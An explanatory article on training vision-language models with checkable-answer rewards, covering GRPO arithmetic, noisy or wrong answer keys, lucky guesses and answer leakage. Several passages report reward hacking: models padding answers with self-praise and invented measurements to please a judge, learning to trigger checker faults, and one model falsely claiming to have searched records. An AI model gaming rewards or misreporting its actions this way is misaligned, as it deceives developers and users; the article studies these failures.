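# Rewarding vision-language models with checkable answers: how multiple-choice and yes/no questions work as a training signal, and where the signal fails

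## How a question with a checkable answer becomes a reward

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use such models to read charts and scanned documents, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts those into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The newest large families, among them Gemini, Claude and GPT, instead train a single network on text and images together. Training by reward works much the same way on both designs, because it only requires a model that assigns a probability to each token it produces.

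Developers first train a vision-language model by imitation, teaching it to predict text and then to reproduce example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own output. The model produces several responses to a question, each response receives a score, and an update to the network's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Princeton built on 600,000 questions from 59 datasets, compared the two kinds of training on the same data. The average score over 30 benchmarks rose from 52.4 to 52.8 with imitation and to 57.2 with reinforcement learning. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because the imitation-trained model learned from answers that included no reasoning.

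In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for text-only models, kept this training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that a text model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with rewards that depended only on final answers and format. Developers of vision-language models adopted the method soon after, and by November 2026 *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) described it as common in the training of such models.

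### One question through the loop

One of the training questions that Sarch and colleagues print is whether any obstacle blocks a robot from reaching a drawer. The options are (A) cannot be determined, (B) no, (C) yes, and (D) partially reachable. The stored reference answer, or answer key, is B.

The training program gives the model the image and the question and samples a group of, say, eight responses. The responses differ because the model picks each token partly at random. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used groups of 64.

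Next, a checker has to find the answer in each response. To make this possible, the model is instructed to put its reasoning between a pair of tags and its final answer in a marked box, as in *Beyond Where to Look* (2026). The checker takes the letter from the box and ignores the rest. *MIRL* (2026) defines the whole reward as 1 if the extracted answer equals the key and 0 if it does not.

Extracting the answer from a model's output is nearly trivial when done with care. Cho and colleagues built a rule-based scorer for their benchmark that takes the last explicit answer in the required form and rejects answers naming several options. A human annotator agreed with it on 599 of 600 outputs. But when they scored the same model outputs with the official code of eight existing benchmarks, accuracy on a benchmark shifted by up to 17.5 points. In training, a careless extractor would introduce similar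 errors into the reward.

Suppose that two of the eight responses end in B. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. What the update needs is a measure of how much better or worse each response was than expected, the advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and uses the other responses to the same question as the yardstick:

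advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general formulas for rewards of 0 and 1, which are +√((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one, where p is the share of the group that is correct. The rarer correct responses are, the larger the advantage each one gets. If only one response in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, whether it came from careful inspection of the picture or from a lucky guess.

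Finally, the program updates the weights. For every token in every response, it divides the token's probability under the new weights by its probability when it was sampled, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the weights to increase the sum of these products. A clipping rule limits what a single step can gain by moving a ratio far from 1. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, though Sarch and colleagues leave it out to allow larger changes.

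Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The +1.73 applies to the sentence that locates the drawer, to any false remark about the room, and to the letter B. Cho and colleagues point out that the update doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward.

### The format bonus

Most recipes add a small reward for following the required format. Sarch and colleagues weight correctness at 0.8 and format at 0.2. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) adds 0.2 times a format score to the answer reward. *DeepSeek-R1* weights the answer and format rewards equally.

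When all eight responses follow the format, the format bonus does not change the advantages. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format, the two correct responses earn 1.0 and the six wrong ones earn 0.2. The advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, because subtracting the mean removes the bonus that all the responses share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If one of the wrong responses breaks the format, its reward falls to 0 and its advantage to about −1.02, while the advantages of the other five wrong responses rise to −0.48.

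*GDEPO* (2026) shows that when a reward adds several parts together, a correct response can receive a negative advantage. In a group of eight, for example, six responses might be correct and well formed, with a reward of 1.0 each, and one might be wrong but well formed, with a reward of 0.2. The eighth is correct but lacks the tags around its reasoning, and it gets 0.8 because the checker can still read its answer. The group mean is 0.875, so the eighth response falls below the mean and training makes it less likely.

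It is unclear whether the format bonus is worth having. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, found no rigorous test of the bonus's value. It cites one project in which the bonus reached its maximum within about 60 training steps, after which it mostly cancels out.

### Groups in which every response agrees

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, even though the program has generated eight responses to it.

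How often this happens depends on p, the chance that a single response is correct, and on the group size G. All G responses are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.5, a group of eight responses contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. The figure is 90% at p = 0.25, 57% at p = 0.9, and 34% at p = 0.05. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed. At p = 0.2, the responses are all right or all wrong in 41% of groups of four, but in only 3% of groups of sixteen.

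In practice, many groups are wasted. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems, sampling eight responses per problem. Under plain GRPO, only 37% to 53% of groups were mixed, meaning they contained both right and wrong answers. One common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards each unanimous group and draws another for the same question, up to a cap. This takes a lot of computation when the question is far too hard or far too easy. Ellison and colleagues instead ran a short trial to predict which questions would start to produce mixed groups, and sampled those more often. For the smaller model on mathematics, this raised the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%.

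A model can learn from correctness only if a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, but a mixed group does not guarantee that there is anything to learn. A model that answers a yes/no question by coin toss will produce mixed groups 99% of the time, and each one will push the weights towards the responses that happened to be correct.

A format bonus can also produce an update based entirely on formatting. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is badly formatted, the rewards differ. The badly formatted response then gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 even though they are just as wrong.

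### Five kinds of checkable question

The loop stays the same when the question type changes. What changes is the checker's test and how much a blind guess can earn.

| Question type | What earns the reward | Average reward for a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | The word matches the key | 1/2 |
| Multiple choice, four options | The letter matches the key | 1/4 |
| Select all that apply, twelve options | Either the whole set matches, or each option counts separately | 1/4,096 for the whole set; 1/2 when options count separately |
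| Number | The value equals the key, or falls within a tolerance | Near zero, but higher for small counts |
| Bounding box | The overlap with the key's box passes a threshold, or the overlap itself is the reward | Low, especially for small objects |

Yes/no questions are the easiest to write and to guess. Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of two-answer questions because the answers are easy to guess. Most existing questions about satellite and aerial images are of this kind, and Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Asking like Socrates*, consider them highly open to reward hacking (raising the reward without gaining the skill). They therefore grouped a dozen or so simple questions and answers with each image. A program falsified some of the answers, turning a yes into a no or changing a count, and the model had to select every pair that matched the image.

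Few responses get such a long list entirely right, so Shao and colleagues give credit per option. The reward is the share of options the model handles correctly, by selecting a true pair or leaving out a false one. With twelve options and two mistakes, it is 10/12, or 0.83. They report that this keeps training stable and forces the model to check each option against the image. The second claim seems too strong, since random guessing on every option still earns half the full reward on average. The design does make it very rare to earn the full reward by luck.

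An ordinary multiple-choice question falls between these. Adding options makes a correct guess less likely. The options can also give the answer away.

Numeric answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice or yes/no answers. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, generates questions that chain several observations about an image, each depending on the one before, and end in a single number. A question enters the training set only if several annotators, working independently, all reach the same number. Adding these questions to the existing training data improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for each of two Qwen3.5 models. Exact matching is less suited to quantities such as distances, because when the correct answer is 5.0 metres, an estimate of 4.9 gets the same reward as an estimate of 50. *Smooth Operator* (2026) proposes a reward that falls gradually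 as the error grows.

For questions that ask where something is, the usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted box and the box in the answer key, divided by the total area they cover. If two 10-by-10-pixel boxes are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels out of 120, for a score of 0.67. With an offset of 4 pixels, the score is 0.43. Under a pass mark of 0.5, the 2-pixel offset gets a reward of 1 and the 4-pixel offset gets 0, whereas Shao and colleagues use the score itself as the reward. Sometimes a point is a more natural answer than a box. *PointRL* (2026) adds rewards for pointing, where many different coordinates on the same object are equally right.

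Graded rewards carry more information than pass/fail rewards, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort them. If seven boxes score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.71, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses this effect in recommendation systems. It finds that the division is harmless for rewards of 0 and 1 but can severely distort fractional rewards in the worst case.

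### A curriculum from 2025

*Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method for training vision-language models on progressively harder question types. Small models had improved quickly on easy tasks but then become unstable on hard ones, sometimes losing skills they already had. The method therefore used three stages of GRPO, starting with yes/no questions, then multiple choice, then open-ended tasks. In the second stage, the reward for questions with several correct options was 1 for the full set, 0.2 for an incomplete set with no wrong picks, and 0 otherwise. In the third stage, the reward for classification depended on the overlap between the predicted and correct categories, and the reward for object detection was 1 if the boxes overlapped by more than 0.5. To restore general abilities, the model was then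 trained to imitate 1,520 examples that GPT-4o had rated above 85 out of 100.

On a 3-billion-parameter model, the curriculum beat plain reinforcement learning on all six tests, by 1.9 to 4.3 points. The gap between reinforcement learning and imitation was sometimes much wider. On mathematics problems unlike those in training, plain reinforcement learning scored 74.1% and imitation scored 30.8%.

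The untrained model's score on the familiar mathematics problems is 47.8% in one table and 71.3% in another, so gains over it are hard to trust, although the trained variants' scores agree between tables. Deng and colleagues also don't describe a run that trained on the same questions in shuffled order, so it is unclear whether the order helped or only the variety. More recent practice points towards variety. Sarch and colleagues train in a single stage on an even mixture of tasks, with ten different checkers and no yes/no datasets. They report gains of 2.9 to 5.4 points on five models that had already been post-trained.

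### Why developers use these questions, and for which aims

Checkable answers are attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that training on them, unlike preference training, requires no human comparisons and no trained reward model. Many suitable questions already exist because researchers have written them for years to test models. A program can sometimes generate more without an annotator. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* includes 4,860 tasks computed from 1,215 videos, such as putting shuffled clips back in order, with the answers taken from the videos themselves.

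A rule is also harder to exploit than a trained judge. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen such models fall to reward hacking in large training runs. Sarch and colleagues had the same problem when they used a language model to grade image descriptions, as some responses began to include praise for their own completeness and invented pixel measurements. Rule-based grading still takes work, because a wrong answer key produces wrong rewards. Sarch and colleagues inspected about 50 examples from each dataset that passed a first screening, and kept 59 of more than 250 candidate datasets.

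Alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, involves more than choosing the right answer. The alignment aim closest to this reward is truthfulness, meaning that what the model asserts is true. But the checker scores only the final answer, not the rest of the response.

An answer is visually grounded if it depends on what the image shows. Li and colleagues consider distinguishing grounded answers from plausible but unsupported ones to be one of the extra difficulties of aligning models that take images. A 1-or-0 reward cannot distinguish them on its own, because a model that answers "no" out of habit gets the same reward as one that answers "no" based on the image. Cho and colleagues tested 22 public variants of one model on questions that require evidence from more than one image. Most of the variants had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the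 best of the 22 gained 1.6 points.

Training on questions with checkable answers can make a model less helpful. When Sarch and colleagues trained a model on every task category except open-ended description and instruction following, its score on those two skills fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it had begun to give terse answers to everything. Changing the prompt and answer format raised the score to 47.7. The score passed its starting point, reaching 70.6, only after they added open-ended tasks with a language model as judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that many vision-language tasks are only partly checkable, since a good response has to satisfy several criteria at once.

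Safety in this setting largely means deciding when to help and when to refuse. That decision can be checked against an answer key if someone has labelled the right choice for each request. *DeepSeek-R1* instead used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The last aim is for a model to signal when it may be wrong. A reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else discourages this, because on a yes/no question a guess earns 0.5 on average and "I cannot tell" earns nothing. An obvious fix is to reward well-calibrated probabilities, but GRPO can undo part of it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examined models that state the probability of an uncertain event, under a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards biased the advantages and pushed the models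 towards overconfidence. Without that division, the expected advantage stayed proportional to the correct one.

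## Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses: what errors in the reward do to training

A checker can compare two letters correctly and still give the wrong reward because the answer key is wrong, the extraction step missed a correct answer, or the model guessed the right letter. Researchers call these errors noise. A false positive rewards a response that did not deserve it, and a false negative withholds a reward from one that did.

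*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors, mostly on mathematics. The error rates it collected vary a lot with the type of checker. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

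### How errors shrink the signal

The false-positive rate is the share of undeserving responses that earn the reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of deserving responses that miss it. A deserving response therefore earns 1 − (false-negative rate) on average, and an undeserving one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

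Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference unchanged, so J measures how much of the intended signal survives. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that scores at random, and negative for one that rewards bad responses more often than good ones. The rule-based checker above has a J of 0.90, and the language model has a J of 0.50.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the same error rates weaken the training signal more on hard questions. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between good and bad responses is J ÷ √(q(1−q)), where q is the share of responses that earn the reward, deserved or not. Take a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so that J is 0.7. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the gap falls from 2.00 to 1.41, about the 30% loss that J alone would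 suggest. On a question that it gets right 5% of the time, the gap falls from 4.59 to 1.65, a loss of 64%, because false rewards outnumber deserved ones by four to one and increase the standard deviation.

Rad and colleagues then follow the share of bad responses through training. If J is positive, the share shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it grows until bad responses dominate. In this model, as long as J stays positive, noise can greatly change how fast training goes but not where it ends. Late in training, the share of bad responses is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps if there are no false negatives, but only to the number of steps if there are some. Removing 99% of the remaining errors would take ten times as many steps without false negatives and a hundred times as many with them.

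The end point stays the same only under the model's assumptions. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when the recipe includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, because noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. J also doesn't capture everything about the errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' text-only code-generation experiments, runs with a J of 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6 when most were false positives. The run without noise reached 20.8.

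### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice and yes/no questions produce false positives even when every answer key is correct. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses reason validly and reach the right answer, while the other 80% guess evenly among the options. With four options, a quarter of the guesses succeed, so 40% of all responses earn the reward and half of those are guesses. On a yes/no question, 60% earn the reward and two thirds of those are guesses. The rest of this table is calculated from the formulas for GRPO's advantages. The last column shows an ideal checker that can recognise valid reasoning.

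| | Four options | Yes/no | Ideal checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that earn the reward | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Guesses among them | 1/2 | 2/3 | none |
| J | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Advantage of a rewarded response | +1.22 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Average advantage of a guess | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

On average, training still favours valid reasoning. With four options, a valid response always gets an advantage of +1.22, while guesses average −0.31 because three in four of them fail. But each lucky guess gets the same +1.22 as a valid solution. About one group of eight in six contains no valid reasoning (0.8 to the eighth power is 17%), and in those groups every positive advantage goes to a guess. Training works despite this because lucky and unlucky guesses roughly cancel over many questions.

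Errors from lucky guesses stop cancelling out when the guesses aren't spread evenly across the options. Suppose that inspecting the image carefully gives the right answer 70% of the time, while a habit such as choosing the most specific option gives it 75% of the time. If the designer wants to reward careful inspection, the habit's successes are false positives, at a rate of 75%, and inspection's failures are false negatives, at a rate of 30%. J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is then −0.05, and training slowly replaces inspection with the habit. Poorly chosen wrong options can create such a habit. A response can also reach the right letter through false reasoning, without any guessing.

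### How often model-written questions have bad keys

Developers increasingly have a model write both the questions and the keys. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a large set of such questions while building a baseline for their method of training models to describe charts. The vision-language model qwen-vl-max was shown 9,985 line charts and wrote about ten four-option questions with keys for each, 95,329 in total. A second model then used software tools to measure the numbers behind each chart, and code compared the results with the keys.

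Only 27.9% of the questions passed the check with their original key. Another 21.5% had a correct answer among the options but needed a corrected key. The remaining 50.6% were ambiguous, impossible to compute from the data, or wrong. About 44% of the questions with an identifiable answer therefore had the wrong key, compared with the 75% expected from random keys.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary photographs. The charts had no value labels, the instructions forbade questions about exact values, and Zhang and colleagues chose time series partly because current models read them badly. A question about the general shape of a curve may also have a sensible answer that no program can compute. Still, nothing in the output of the model that wrote these questions showed which keys were bad.

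The damage from a wrong key depends on the question type. On a yes/no question, a wrong key rewards every wrong answer and rejects every right one. If a share w of yes/no keys is wrong, J averages 1 − 2w. With four options, a wrong key also rejects every right answer but rewards only one of the three wrong ones. If the model's mistakes spread evenly over those three, J averages 1 − 4w/3. With 44% of keys wrong, J would be about 0.4 for four-option questions and 0.1 for yes/no questions. Both averages are positive only because the questions with correct keys outweigh those with wrong keys. On a yes/no question with a wrong key, J is −1, and repeated training on that question teaches the model the wrong answer.

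### Flipping rewards and corrupting labels

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error affects good or bad responses at a fixed rate, regardless of what the question or response contains. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or response, such as a keyword or an output format, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

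The best-known test of random errors is a text-only experiment. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO rather than GRPO. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the reward of every response from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1, as a wrong key does for a yes/no question. The model started at 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards. With 40% of questions flipped, which makes J 0.2, it still peaked at 72.02%. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

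The result does not carry over to every model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. They also rewarded Qwen for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, close to the earlier 72%, before its responses grew so long that they exceeded the length limit. Most of the improvement from 5% evidently did not require information about which answers were right.

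Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the closest test for vision-language models in *From Exploration to Exploitation*. In one task, the model had to point at a named element in a screenshot, such as a button. They trained on 500 examples with GRPO, tested on 500 others, and corrupted a share of the answer keys by moving the target box to a random place that did not overlap the true one. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent.

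| Model | Untrained | All keys wrong | Half wrong | One in five wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6 | 49.2 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 66.8 |

When half the answer keys were wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost about half the benefit of GRPO training. It finished 6 points below the run with clean keys, which gained 11.6 points in total. Xu and colleagues cite the 6-point gap in describing GRPO as moderately robust. The four models kept between 45% and 63% of the gain they made with clean keys when half the keys were wrong, and between 80% and 97% when one in five was. With 500 test questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

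Part of that loss could come from having fewer correct examples, but another of their experiments suggests that wrong keys are also harmful in themselves. When they added 250 examples with wrong keys to all 500 correct ones, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 78.0%, compared with 82.2% when it trained on the correct examples alone.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the damage isn't worse because GRPO skips many wrong keys automatically. If the model is good enough to point at the true button in all of its responses, a misplaced box gives every response a reward of 0, and the question drops out of the update. Results from a second task, naming the breed of a cat or dog from 37 choices, fit this explanation only partly. With half the keys replaced by random breeds, the model rose from 59.2% to 68.5%, about 80% of the gain it made with clean keys, which took it to 70.7%. With every key wrong, it fell to 54.7%,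 so some wrong keys did affect training.

Both tasks are also a mild test of wrong answer keys. A random box or breed rarely matches what the model would have said, so nearly all the errors are false negatives. In a yes/no question, however, a wrong key rewards every wrong answer. Human annotators are also more likely to confuse two similar breeds than to pick one at random, and a model may well make the same mistake and be rewarded for it.

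### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors can do far more damage than their initial rate suggests. Egashira and colleagues showed this with text-only toy arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could compute the true accuracy at every step. With a correct checker, training raised the accuracy of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then built specific faults into the checker.

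False negatives mostly delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

False positives had more varied effects. In one experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The models changed how they answered rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and then stated an arbitrary number as its output. The reward reinforced this way of answering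 over working out the sum.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a correct checker. If the trigger is common at the start and tends to accompany wrong answers, accuracy collapses. If it tends to accompany right answers, accuracy levels off, because soon every response earns the reward and none scores better than another. A rare trigger that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

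The starting error rate is therefore a poor predictor of final accuracy. Accuracy levelled off when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true value. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to worse final accuracy, apparently because the models learned to overshoot or undershoot. This matters for visual questions about counts, distances and positions, where checkers often allow a tolerance.

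On multiple-choice questions, a keyword in the reasoning does not affect the reward if the checker uses only the final letter. The trigger would have to be in the answers themselves, such as one kind of option being correct too often in the dataset. The toy experiments did not test this or use images.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In 2025, *Spurious Rewards*, a paper from a group at the University of Washington, reported that even random rewards could improve a model's mathematics. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of broken reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. An earlier account by one of the paper's co-authors, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards and 23.2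 for rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer.

With random rewards J is zero, so the model cannot have learned from the reward which answers were right. One explanation is that the test problems and their solutions were already in its training data, in which case almost any further training might make the model more likely to recall them. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the Qwen model. On a benchmark without contaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

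*Spurious Rewards* gives a different explanation. GRPO's clipping rule favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. For Qwen2.5-Math, these include reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to produce correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from the broken rewards or got worse. A later study argues that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a training signal, and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. The explanations are compatible, since a model could both remember a problem and tend to use a particular style of solving it.

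*Spurious Rewards* also trained on answer keys that were supposed to be all wrong, and the result was still within 5 points of training on correct keys. The keys were Qwen's supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) sampled 20 of these keys and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data, because some problems had several valid answers and some answers were correct but in an unexpected form.

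After this cleaning, the model trained on wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also found that the wrong keys were easy for the model to match because they were mistakes it already tended to make, and that training made it more confident in those mistakes. This is a worse case than the misplaced boxes of Xu and colleagues. If one vision-language model writes the keys for another, and both tend to misread images in the same way, the wrong keys may also match mistakes the trained model already tends to make.

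A model's score can rise after training even if the reward carried no information, because the model may have learned the answer format, adopted a more suitable style of reasoning, or remembered test questions. A control run with random or format-only rewards can separate these effects from what the answer keys contributed, especially if the comparison uses a test newer than the model and more than one model family.

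Xu and colleagues ran a control of this sort for images. On the pointing task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained only 0.4 points with every key wrong, so nearly all of its 11.6-point gain with clean keys depended on the keys. The result was different for object detection, where they trained Qwen2-VL-2B to draw boxes around objects with every box in the key wrong, and added a term that rewarded confident output. Its score rose from 9.56 to 15.94, almost as high as the 16.00 that plain GRPO reached with correct boxes.

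### Correcting for noise

If the error rates are known, subtracting the false-positive rate from the reward and dividing the result by J gives a reward that is right on average. This works because the average noisy reward equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. With false positives at 20% and false negatives at 10%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. The method works less well when the checker is less accurate. At a J of 0.1, the division multiplies every reward by ten, including undeserved ones.

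In GRPO, the correction has to come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, just as it cancels a shared format bonus. Even then, if the error rates are the same for all questions, the correction multiplies every update by the same factor. Egashira and colleagues make this point about an earlier method, whose correction they say effectively changes the learning rate.

The reported gains are modest. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Cai and colleagues (2025) needed only the false-negative rate, which they estimated by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that their correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to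 2.8 points with real checkers. All of these experiments were on text.

Wrong keys are harder to correct for, because the error rate doesn't identify which keys are wrong, and every response to a miskeyed question gets its reward from the same bad key. Zhu and Kang tried five improved algorithms, including a correction supplied with the true error rates, on data with half the keys wrong. None did meaningfully better than plain GRPO, and all finished more than 3 points below training on correct keys. The correction is limited in the same way with lucky guesses, because the designer knows in advance that a quarter of uniformly random guesses among four options will succeed, but not which of the successful responses were guesses. Adding plausible options or asking for a number raises J directly.

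Xu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the error rates. For the first 800 of 1,000 training steps, it encourages varied output so that the model does not settle on wrong keys too early. For the last 200, it encourages confident output. With half the keys wrong, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on the pointing task from 76.2% to 80.2%. It made almost no difference on pet breeds and lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's pointing score from 32.8% to 25.2%.

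Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a correct one to counter faults that a model can learn to trigger. Using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to raise accuracy above its plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong keys was to check the keys again. Zhu and Kang did this by hand for 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5 to 12 points higher than models trained on the original. Checking by program takes less work, but it can narrow what the questions cover. Of the chart questions that passed Zhang and colleagues' check, 99.4% required the model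 to choose among four time intervals.

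## What the answer options give away

A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a model that reads the options can often do better. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, describes a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other items don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. *BenchMarker* treats the odd-one-out guess as more of a concern than the inference, because the inference amounts to answering the question as intended. If the question is about an image, both are answer leakage, since neither requires looking at the image, and a checker rewards both in full.

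### Adding, replacing and removing the options

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how much models depend on the answer options by changing them in three ways. They took questions without options from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and VisualSimpleQA, a similar set with images. GPT-4.1, with human help, then wrote five plausible wrong answers to go with each right one.

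Adding six answer options to an open question should raise a model's score through luck alone. If a model answers a share a of the open questions correctly and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, its expected score is a + (1 − a)/6, so a model at 40% should reach 50%. The models consistently gained more than this. But the formula assumes that a model can't rule out any options on the questions it would otherwise miss. A model that can rule out three of the six guesses right a third of the time, so the extra gain reflects both partial knowledge and clues in the options.

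One of the printed examples contains such a clue. The question asks when legislators introduced a resolution against the governor of South Dakota. Without options, Qwen2.5-72B answered February 18, 2021. With options, it described searching the legislature's records, which it had not done, and correctly chose February 24, 2022. Five of the six options fall in February, five fall in 2022, and the 24th is the only day that appears twice. Combining the most common month, day and year gives the correct date. Nobody knows whether the model chose its answer this way, but anyone who writes wrong options by altering the right one can easily leave this kind of clue.

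Liu and colleagues then replaced the right option with "none of the above" in questions from MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, and MMLU-Pro, a harder text-only set in which most questions have ten options. They used a language model to judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final choice. The mismatch rate was 18% with the normal options and 50% with "none of the above". In one response, the reasoning led to "forest", which was no longer an option, but the final answer was "home".

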